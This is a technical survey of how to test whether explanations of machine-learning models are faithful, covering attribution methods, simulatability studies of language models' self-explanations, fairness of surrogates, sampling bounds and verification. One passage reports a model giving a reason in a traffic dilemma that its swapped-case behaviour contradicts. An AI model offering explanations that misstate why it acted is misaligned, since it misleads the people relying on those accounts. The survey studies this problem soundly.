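Cinà and colleagues concede that their method relies on faithful attributions, but one of their conclusions ignores this limit. They trained a network to judge whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in an image. It was right 91.5% of the time, but SHAP usually assigned less than half of the attribution to the red, largest and smallest shapes, the only ones that determine the answer. They take this as proof that the network relies on spurious correlations. It may well do so, but SHAP scores alone can't prove it. Changing the irrelevant shapes and checking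 whether the output changes would be a more direct test.

### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Testing it means comparing the reader's predictions with the model's outputs. It suits text explanations, which come with no scores to check. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives the underlying idea that explaining one answer implies being able to answer many similar questions. For example, "we declined the loan because debt exceeds 40% of income" also suggests what would happen to the same applicant with less debt.

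In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test 18 language models' explanations of their own answers. The models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven data sets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in traffic. A typical question described a patient in a few lines and asked whether he had heart disease.

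For each question, the team selected a related one from the same data set, usually a real record that differed in at most two features. Real records avoid the medically inconsistent patients that automatic editing can create. There were 1,000 such pairs per data set. Five language models acted as predictors. Each saw the original question, the model's answer and the related question, and predicted the answer to the related question once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

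normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means that the explanation made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that it made predictions worse. These are the results for some of the models, averaged over the predictors:

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
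|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but size made no consistent difference among the proprietary models.

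Mayne and colleagues call the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one of them, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. The column may overstate how often explanations misled the predictors, because it counts every case in which all five were wrong after reading the explanation, even if they would have been wrong without it.

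The normalized gain also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. The gain there was −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. To estimate how many, the team asked two models the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always gave the model's most common answer to each question would have reached a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both are far above the measured values, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

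### Correct predictions for the wrong reasons

An explanation can lead to correct predictions and still describe the model wrongly. In the toy lending example, take the applicant with high income, low debt and group membership, and the three others who differ from her in one feature. A reader who assumes that all three get the same decision as she does is right about two of them. With the false explanation "only income matters", the reader is right about all three, for a normalized gain of 1. If the test also includes applicants who differ from her in two features, the reader wrongly predicts approval for the one with high income, high debt and no group membership, and the gain falls to 0.75.

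Predictors may also rely on what they already know. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that had to predict a text classifier's labels. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. On several data sets, predictors that saw only the task and the class names scored above 70%. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about how it worked.

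Explanations then added little. In one test with short biographies, a method that described the class "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" had an average score of 71.2%. Another method described the same class with words like "scholarship" and "professor" and had the same score. A small gain can therefore mean that the explanation was poor or that the predictor didn't use it. Three of the four predictor models showed small gains, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, showed the reverse.

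Researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop predictors from solving the task directly. But Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing what the labels mean. A fake explanation that only linked "Class_0" to "surgeon" outscored every real method of the same type. They recommend including the fake explanation as a baseline, testing more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using several predictor models.

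Mayne and colleagues' design deals with part of this problem. Prior knowledge helps the predictor with and without the explanation, so it can't produce a gain by itself. The predictor also sees the model's original answer both times, so an explanation can't produce a gain just by revealing it. But without explanations, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. When the model's answer stayed the same, they were wrong in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Any firm argument for the original answer might have had a similar effect, even if the reasons in it were wrong.

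To test this, the team replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used only predictors from outside both families. These are the normalized gains:

| Family | Own explanations | Other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

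A model's own explanations were better than other models' in every family, which Mayne and colleagues attribute to privileged self-knowledge. But other models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain. This may be because different models decide in much the same way, so that one model's explanation is largely true of another, or because a sensible argument for the answer is enough, whichever model writes it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, so it clearly ties only the difference of about two to four points to the model being explained.

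Fluent prose alone does not seem to help readers much. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model rewrote the top-ranked evidence from attribution methods as fluent text, with only very small gains. Plain template sentences built around the most important sentence of the input helped much more.

The gain also depends on the reader. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 points and of the other three by 11 to 12. The gain may be different again for human readers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) ran a similar comparison with human users as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

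*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. Their automated system found thousands of such behaviours and tested edits to the prompts. A separate language model then read each conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

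This predictor could also use one of three tools that read the target model's internal activations. One answered questions about them, another described them in words, and the third split them into labelled features. All three had helped researchers find hidden behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models, but here none of them improved predictions over reading the conversation alone. Predictors from three companies gave similar results.

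The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the tool that produced descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The predictor had to guess the cause from hints. Sometimes a tool's output corrected the predictor, for instance by revealing an association the model had memorised, but other outputs lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out these gains.

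## Whether output agreement carries over to other properties

High output agreement, which is easy to measure, sometimes means that an explanation is also right about the other things readers want to know about the model. How far this holds depends on which inputs the explanation and the model disagree on.

### How wrong the approval gap can be

Suppose an auditor uses a surrogate E to find the gap between a lender's approval rates for two groups, a and b. If we count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, the surrogate's error in the gap is

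error in gap = (mean of E − M in group a) − (mean of E − M in group b)

The difference E − M is 0 for applicants on whom the two agree, and +1 or −1 for the others. Its mean in a group can't be further from zero than the group's disagreement rate d. The size of the error is therefore at most

d(a) + d(b)

Overall agreement fixes only the average of these two rates, weighted by the size of each group. If agreement is 98% and group a makes up 5% of applicants, all the disagreement could fall in group a. The surrogate would then be wrong about 40% of the group, since 2% is two fifths of 5%, and the gap could be wrong by 40 percentage points. With 98% agreement, the worst case depends on the size of the smaller group:

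| Smaller group's share of applicants | Largest possible error in the gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 points |
| 20% | 10 points |
| 5% | 40 points |
| 2% | 100 points |

In the toy lender example, the surrogate is wrong about a quarter of group members and right about everyone else. The bound is therefore 25 points, which is exactly the surrogate's error in the gap, so the disagreement rates alone cannot give a tighter bound.

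*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* proves the equation for the error. The equation also shows that the bound is often too pessimistic, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out within a group. A surrogate that wrongly approves 10% of a group and wrongly rejects another 10% is wrong about 20% of the group but has the right approval rate. Equal disagreement rates between groups don't guarantee an accurate gap in approval rates. If the surrogate wrongly approves 10% of one group and wrongly rejects 10% of the other, the gap is wrong by 20 percentage points.

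### Differences between groups in practice

In *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea that an explanation should preserve a model's fairness properties. They count a fairness measure, such as the approval gap, as preserved if its values for the model and the surrogate differ by no more than a chosen tolerance.

In one example, a model outputs yes for members of one group when their score is above 5, and for members of the other when it is above 6. A surrogate with a single threshold of 5.5 is wrong for both groups and hides that the model treats them differently. When the group with the higher threshold made up 27% of the population, LIME's surrogate had a threshold close to 5, so most of the errors fell on the minority. A surrogate can therefore make a model look fairer even if nobody intended it to.

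Dai and colleagues suggest that the quantity LIME minimizes include a penalty proportional to the difference between the model's approval gap and the surrogate's. They tried this on a neural network trained on COMPAS data and called the results promising, but they present the method as a starting point for discussion.

*The Road to Explainability* measured how much output agreement differs between groups in four data sets. For each one, the researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, a shallow decision tree and a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the models received sex or race as an input. These are the results for LIME and the neural network:

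| Prediction | Groups | Difference in agreement between groups | Error in the gap between average predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | two sexes | 20.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Passing the bar exam | five racial groups | 12.2 points | 3.8 points |
| Death in intensive care | two sexes | 1.4 points | 1.7 points |
| Reoffending | two racial groups | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |

For data with five groups, the figures are averages over all pairs of groups. The third column compares yes/no answers, while the last compares predicted probabilities, so errors in opposite directions cancel. On the income data, LIME was much less reliable for one sex than for the other, but using it to compare their average predictions would have given an error of less than a point. The difference in agreement therefore matters mainly to individuals, because members of one group are more likely to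 receive an explanation that contradicts the model's decision.

The group with worse explanations can be the majority. On the income data, agreement in the worse-off group was 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below that in the other group. This is only possible if the worse-off group made up about two thirds of the people.

The other methods had smaller differences, ranging from 0.1 to 7.4 points for trees and additive models. LIME and SHAP did worse when restricted to fewer features, which is a common way to make explanations readable. Giving more weight to LIME's mistakes during training helped on three of the four data sets, while training trees on equal numbers from each group made little difference in most cases.

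Making the model itself fairer cut the tree's difference on the bar-exam data from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the model's probability of ranking a student who passed above one who failed also dropped from 83% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

*The Road to Explainability* also simulates a law-school admissions officer who makes worse decisions when explanations are poor. Large differences in explanation quality between men and women led to more than 200 extra mistakes among 60,000 applicants. This result depends heavily on the probabilities of a correct decision used in the simulation. The researchers took the probabilities for good explanations from a study of beer reviews and assumed the ones for poor explanations.

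#### Equal agreement, unequal attributions

With all the features available, SHAP had no difference in agreement. This follows from how its scores add up and doesn't show that the scores are equally good for everyone. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested the scores themselves by adding small random changes to all but the five highest-scoring features and measuring how far the model's predicted probability moved. The probability should move little if the scores are right.

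For SHAP, the movement differed significantly between groups in three of six tests, covering credit, student performance and COMPAS data. Across the study's six attribution methods, 11 of 36 tests found a significant difference, seven for neural networks and four for logistic regression. The study also compared the groups on whether the scores were stable, repeatable and concentrated on few features, and on whether the top features matched the largest weights of a logistic regression. Altogether, 30 of 162 tests (18.5%) were significant, while chance alone would produce about eight at the usual 5% threshold.

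A difference in this test can also come from the model. Predicted probabilities tend to move most for people near the borderline, so they would move more in a group with more borderline cases, even if that group's scores were equally good.

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) looked for causes of the differences between groups by simulating populations and varying one possible cause at a time. The differences grew when the training data covered only part of the disadvantaged group's range, when the same features predicted different outcomes in the two groups, and when the model lacked a relevant feature. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. The case where the same features predict different outcomes resembles the example with thresholds of 5 and 6, in which a simple surrogate can't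 fit both groups at once.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) extends the question to text. It compares explanations for pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, so the rest of the sentence can't account for any difference in the explanations. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) still treats unequal explanation quality as a problem, citing a study of healthcare predictions in which LIME and SHAP were significantly less faithful for minority patients.

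### Agreement without the model's accuracy

People often use a surrogate to learn why a model predicts well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether high agreement justifies this. He trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, fitted a linear surrogate to its outputs, and compared both with an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs. R² is the share of variation that a set of predictions accounts for:

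| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with the network's outputs | 0.92 |
| Network with actual costs | 0.87 |
| Ordinary linear model with actual costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with actual costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than the ordinary linear model. No linear surrogate can beat the best linear fit to the same data, so even a perfect fitting procedure would have lost the network's whole advantage over the linear model, the difference between 0.78 and 0.87. That advantage comes from the nonlinear part of the network, which contributes little to the variation in its outputs.

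The further drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If the network's errors had no linear pattern, its best linear surrogate would be the ordinary linear model, which scores 0.78. If all four figures described the same data, a score of 0.67 would mean that most of the network's errors followed a linear pattern, and that a simple linear correction would raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. This seems unlikely for a well-trained network, so the drop may come from how this particular network or surrogate was fitted.

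In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network to predict California house prices using only data from the middle 80% of the income range. In that range, the surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65, and its typical error in predicting prices was larger than the network's (0.72 compared with 0.52). In the top 10% of incomes, the R² was again about 0.65, but the surrogate's error was smaller than the network's (0.84 compared with 0.93). The network predicted prices less accurately in this group even though its agreement with the surrogate was about the same, so an unchanged agreement score is no evidence that a model still works on a new population.

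### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Agreement itself can also fall when the inputs change. Researchers often simplify a network's internals before studying them, for example by compressing its internal values to a few dimensions that they can plot. They then check that the simplified network still gives the same outputs as the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) repeats this check on inputs unlike the training data.

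In one experiment, small transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to predict which type of bracket closes next in strings with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. Compressing the values that control attention in a network's second layer to four dimensions left nearly 100% of its predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed version often gave different answers, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated the original's accuracy.

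Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the single highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original on one kind of unfamiliar input, new patterns, but not on another, deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original. A researcher relying on it would therefore have overestimated how well the network handles deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues think compression keeps coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and loses finer distinctions. The coarse information is enough for familiar strings, but longer or more deeply nested strings also need the finer distinctions. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but the simplification could still lose a feature the network represents only weakly.

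The same problem appeared in larger networks that completed computer code. When the networks were trained on Java, their simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Agreement fell most when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one component that seems to handle such copying reduced agreement on these predictions to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. Agreement did not clearly fall on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

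The experiments used small networks and simplified only one component at a time. But the risk is general. *Position* (2026) warns that testing an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. It recommends testing whether an explanation predicts when the model will fail and which interventions would change its behaviour.

### Language models as stand-ins for each other

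Researchers outside the large AI companies usually can't examine the internals of those companies' models, so they study models with public weights as surrogates and hope the findings carry over. These surrogates were not trained to imitate the target model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

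Their main test used 3,270 yes/no questions, each with a passage of text. They recorded each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change, which serves as the sentence's attribution. For each pair of models they calculated r², the share of variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. These are the medians over all pairs:

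| Questions and deletions | r² for outputs | r² for attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All questions, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

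In the first two rows, models that give similar answers often respond differently when part of the text is missing. Repeated measurements of the same attributions gave an r² of at least 0.913, so measurement noise doesn't explain the difference. Across this and other tests of reading and reasoning, outputs agreed more closely than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

The later rows complicate this conclusion. When all questions are pooled, much of the agreement on outputs comes from the models saying "true" to one set of questions and "false" to another. Among questions with the same correct answer, agreement depends only on differences in confidence, and the models agree less on those. When both models are right, attributions agree better than outputs. Chlenski and colleagues treat this reversal as a diagnostic, since selecting only questions that both models get right removes much of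 the variation in outputs and so tends to lower the r² for outputs. Even so, the high pooled figure for outputs overstates how similar the models are.

Similar internals were no more reliable a sign of similar attributions. Average attention patterns had a median r² of 0.904 between open models, but one model's attention accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in another's attributions. Deleting a sentence changed the internal values of different models by similar amounts (0.843), but the changes differed more in how far they pointed towards one answer or the other (0.201).

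An open model can still be useful for some questions. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the two models shared the same most influential sentence 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would have found GPT-4o's most influential sentence 29% of the time, and picking one by word overlap would have found it 63% of the time. On the other questions, the match rate between Qwen and GPT-4o fell to 47%. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the questions on which the two models' most influential sentences matched.

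The study covers only questions with a fixed set of answers. It leaves out Claude and GPT-5 models because the probabilities needed for the test aren't available for them. The models may also differ more on texts with deletions than on ordinary ones.

### When agreement is enough

If an explanation and a model agree on every possible input, they are the same function, so they share every property that depends only on inputs and outputs, such as the approval gap in any population. They can differ only in how they compute the result. This is the best argument for output agreement. A weaker version holds when agreement is imperfect, as long as analysts measure agreement on the inputs that matter for the property.

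For the approval gap, that means measuring agreement in each group separately, as *The Road to Explainability* recommends. If agreement is 98% in both groups, the gap can't be wrong by more than 4 points, however small either group is. By contrast, 98% agreement overall allows an error of up to 40 points when the smaller group is 5% of applicants. An analyst who also records whether each disagreement is a wrong approval or a wrong rejection can calculate the error exactly.

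The same approach can be used to estimate how often group membership changes a decision. The analyst tests agreement on real applicants and on copies with group membership switched. If the model and the surrogate agree on both versions of an applicant, they also agree on whether the switch changes the decision. The surrogate's error in the share of affected applicants is therefore at most the sum of the two disagreement rates. In the toy example each rate is 1/8, so the bound is 1/4. The surrogate's error equals this bound too, because switching membership changes the model's decision for a quarter of applicants and never changes the surrogate's. If both rates were 1% and the surrogate ignored membership, the analyst could conclude that membership affects at most 2% of the model's decisions, but not that it affects none.

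A deletion-based attribution is also a difference between two outputs, one on the full text and one on the shortened text. If two models' outputs differ by at most e on both texts, their attributions differ by at most 2e. But deleting one word may change the output by less than e, in which case close agreement on outputs is little evidence of agreement on the attribution. This may be one reason agreement between the language models was so much lower for words than for sentences.

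Measuring agreement by group also protects only the groups someone chose to check. A surrogate that agrees with the model on 98% of women could still disagree with it on 40% of women over 60, if they make up 5% of the women. *The Road to Explainability* did not test such combinations of characteristics because its samples were too small.

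## What sampling can and cannot establish

Output agreement is an average over a distribution D, but an analyst sees only a sample from D. The sample size needed depends on the claim, and for some claims no sample is large enough.

### Agreement and confidence

An analyst might report with 95% confidence that a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on more than 99% of applicants. The 99% refers to how often the surrogate and the model agree, which doesn't depend on how many applicants the analyst tests. The 95% means that if many analysts applied the same test to surrogates that fall short of the 99% standard, at most 5% of the analysts would wrongly pass one. It is not the probability that this particular surrogate meets the standard, which also depends on how common such surrogates are.

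The simplest test passes a surrogate that matches the model on all of n random inputs. If the true disagreement rate is 1% or more, the chance of passing is at most 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299.

Most surrogates disagree with the model somewhere, so analysts usually want an estimate of the rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a sample share misses the true share by ε or more:

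P(error of at least ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right side to 5% and ε to 2 points gives n = 4,612. To estimate the shares for k properties from the same inputs and have all of them within ε at once, the analyst allows each estimate at most a 5%/k chance of being off by more than ε. The required n then grows with the logarithm of k, so 100 properties need little more than twice as many inputs as one.

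| Claim, at 95% confidence | Random inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Disagreement is below 1% (none seen) | 299 |
| Disagreement is below 0.1% (none seen) | 2,995 |
| The estimated share is within 2 points | 4,612 |
| 100 estimated shares are all within 2 points | 10,368 |

These sample sizes don't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, but only inputs relevant to the claim count toward them. To estimate agreement within 2 points for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, an analyst needs 4,612 members of that group, or about 92,000 applicants if sampling from the whole population.

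The analyst must also choose the explanation before drawing the sample. Suppose 20 surrogates are each wrong on exactly 1% of inputs, and someone tests each one on 299 fresh inputs. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. Ozaki and colleagues' bound for extracted trees requires more inputs for the same reason.

### Claims about every input

The figures in the table concern averages, but "the output never depends on gender" is a claim about every input. If switching gender changes none of 299 random applicants' decisions, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that it would change fewer than 1% of all decisions, which could still mean almost 10,000 changed decisions among a million applicants.

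More sampling lowers this ceiling but never brings it to zero. If the model misbehaves in a region with a probability of one in a million, it takes about 3 million draws to have a 95% chance of hitting that region at least once. If D gives the region no probability, random draws will never hit it.

An analyst can often find a violation sooner with a targeted search than with random sampling, for instance by altering inputs on which the explanation already does badly. But if the targeted search finds no violation, there is no simple formula for what can be concluded, because the inputs were not independent draws from D.

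Finite testing can settle a universal claim in two situations. One is when the analyst can check every case, as with the toy lender's eight rows. The other is when the analyst knows something about the model in advance, such as a limit on how fast its output can change, so that each query also covers nearby inputs.

### Estimating fidelity in a chosen region

The calculations so far assume that the analyst can draw random inputs from the region of interest. That is difficult when logical rules define the region, because most random combinations of features break them. Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, solve this with software that samples solutions of logical formulas. Their tool, CLIME, is a version of LIME whose altered copies all obey the user's constraints, such as "students are unmarried and under 35". Each valid combination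 has the same or very nearly the same chance of selection.

They define true fidelity ρ as the share of all valid combinations on which the explanation and the model choose the same class. With probability at least 1 − δ, their estimate lies between (1 − ε)ρ and (1 + ε)ρ. The permitted error is therefore proportional to ρ, so for ε = 0.1 it is 0.09 when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.001 when ρ is 0.01. Estimating such a low ρ that precisely takes a great many samples, and it is unnecessary because nobody would use an explanation that agrees with the model only 1% of the time.

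The algorithm therefore starts with a check that takes less computation. The user sets a threshold γ below which the explanation is unacceptable, and the algorithm stops if the fidelity in a first sample is no higher than γ. With γ = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first sample has 294 inputs. If the explanation passes, a second stage estimates ρ to the guaranteed precision.

Shrotri and colleagues compared this procedure with the model counting that Narodytska and colleagues had used to check Anchors. On 150 problems from that earlier work, the procedure gave the same kind of guarantee and ran 7.5 times faster on average. It also works for any model the analyst can query, whereas counting requires translating the model into a logical formula.

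They then explained random forests (large collections of decision trees) trained on two data sets. One forest predicted whether a bank's client would open a term deposit, and the other whether a person earned more than $50,000:

| Inputs allowed | Average fidelity |
|---|---|
| Bank clients, no constraints | 0.90 |
| Bank clients, consistent records only | 0.89 |
| The same, and never contacted before | 0.98 |
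| Men without a college degree | 0.68 |
| The same, with capital gains and losses unknown | 0.98 |

An accurate estimate of 0.68 is useful because it shows that a linear explanation doesn't suit this group. Narrowing the group raises fidelity, but the new explanation then covers fewer people. The figures also weight every valid combination equally, so 0.98 isn't the agreement rate among real men without degrees. Shrotri and colleagues note that their samplers can use other weights, which would bring the estimate closer to the rate in a real population.

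### Searching for the region where an explanation holds

CLIME's users choose a region and learn the explanation's fidelity there. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead fix a minimum fidelity θ and look for the largest box around an input x in which the explanation of x has at least that fidelity everywhere. The box extends the same distance w from x in every feature, and fidelity at a point z is 1 − |M(z) − E(z)|.

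Their algorithm, Ecertify, tries one box after another. It samples up to Q points in the part of each box that it hasn't yet approved. If any point falls below θ, it tries a smaller box, halfway between the last approved size and the failed one. If none does, it approves the box and tries a larger one. After a set number of rounds, it returns the largest approved box.

The team offers three ways to choose the points. The first draws them uniformly. The second draws random centres and samples around each. The third does the same but repeatedly drops the half of the centres with the best fidelity, which concentrates the search where a violation seems most likely.

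For uniform sampling in a given region, the guarantee is

P(lowest fidelity found is within ε of the true minimum) ≥ 1 − e^(−Q · F)

where F is the share of the region with fidelity within ε of the true minimum. If F is 1%, 300 queries give 95% confidence. If F is one in a million, it takes 3 million, as with any other rare region. The difficulty is that nobody knows F. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities they have sampled, but a sample that missed a small pocket of low fidelity gives little indication that the pocket exists. The estimated guarantee is therefore least reliable when the analyst most needs it.

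A synthetic test with 1 to 10,000 features gave good results. The correct width was known to be w = 1/d for d features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries, the uniform strategy found this width in 0.6 seconds, and the adaptive strategy came within 10% in 5 seconds. A general optimization toolbox took almost five minutes.

The success of uniform sampling here is puzzling. As the paper describes the test, fidelity drops below θ only where the feature values sum to more than 1 or less than −1. In a box twice the correct width, 1,000 random values nearly always cancel out, so the chance that any of 10,000 draws reaches a violation is far below one in a trillion. Uniform sampling should therefore have approved that box. A detail missing from the description may explain the result, but the calculation shows how easily random points miss the corners of a box with many features.

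On real data, LIME's approved boxes were usually larger than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at x but becomes inaccurate sooner as inputs move away from x. For one credit applicant, LIME's fidelity was below the threshold of 0.75 even at x, so LIME had no trust region, while SHAP had one.

A trust region also lets an analyst reuse an explanation. On credit data with 23 features, reuse cut the number of queries by more than 80% compared with running LIME on every applicant. However, the team counted an applicant as covered if the top 60% of features fell inside the region. The guarantee doesn't extend to applicants whose other features lie outside it, although most of them met the threshold when the team checked. Explanations of applicants inside a region shared 85% of their top five features with the original explanation, modestly more than the 77% for applicants outside.

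If the analyst knows that the model's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, part of the region needs no queries. If a linear explanation matches the model at x and its weight vector has norm a, then moving a distance r from x changes the model's output by at most l · r and the explanation's by at most a · r, so the two differ by at most (a + l) · r. With a = l = 1 and a tolerance of 0.25, the explanation is within tolerance at every point within 0.125 of x. This guarantee has no exceptions, but it depends on a limit l that queries alone can't prove.

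### Auditors who cannot choose their queries

People outside a company often can't choose the inputs to its model. A group of rejected applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received, but they couldn't run the model on invented cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many cases such a group would need to audit the explanations.

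A local explanation here consists of a region around an input x and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model in that region. Its local loss is the probability that the two disagree on a random input from the region. The auditor chooses a threshold γ and wants to know what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ. To test an explanation, the auditor needs other people in the pool who fall in its region. If each region covers one person in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 has about ten people in each. If each covers one in a million, most regions contain only the person who received the explanation.

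The smallest probability of any region is called the locality λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditing method there is a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. With tolerances of at most ε for the auditor's errors, the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if the number of cases is no more than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases on the order of 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²), ignoring logarithms. It splits the cases into two halves and uses one to test the explanations in the other. Large regions are therefore feasible to audit, and small ones aren't in the worst case.

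The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different class from the other two. If a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere covers a ball around that point, then either it is wrong on at least a sixth of its region, or the region has probability at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that probability is less than one in a billion. For regions that small and tolerances of 0.01, the lower bound is about 84,000 cases, using the constants in the proof. With 100 features, it rises to about 10^40.

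This is a worst case, and a particular company's explanations may be easier to audit. The framework also leaves out SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. But the obstacle comes from the auditor's limited access as much as from the explanations. Someone who can generate inputs inside a region and query the model on them needs only 299 matches to conclude that the local loss is below 1%, however small the region is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore call for third-party auditors with more access to the model. They add that a low local loss is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can match the model's outputs and still mislead.

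Cryptography can instead let outsiders verify how an explanation was computed. In *ExpProof* (2025), a bank publicly commits to one set of model weights and sends each customer a decision, an explanation and a mathematical proof. Without seeing the weights, the customer can confirm that the bank used them and the agreed version of LIME to compute the explanation. This prevents the bank from inventing explanations, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanation is faithful, because a correctly computed linear fit can still approximate the model poorly.

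### Formal verification

An analyst with the full model can sometimes prove a universal claim. Suppose a lender approves whenever 2 · income − debt exceeds 1, with both features on a standard scale. If income is between 2 and 3 and debt is between 0 and 1, the score is at least 2 · 2 − 1 = 3, so the lender approves every such applicant. This calculation covers infinitely many applicants and holds whatever their distribution.

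Verification software passes ranges of values through a network layer by layer. The ranges widen because the software treats units separately, ignoring that they may cancel each other out. If the final range is too wide to settle the claim, the software splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or it runs out of time.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a benchmark called LinearizeNN, based on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The task is to prove that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear model throughout a region, which is very close to the problem of certifying a trust region. A successful proof would establish what Ecertify can only make probable.

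The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked 7 tools and had 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. These examples from 2026 show the range of problems:

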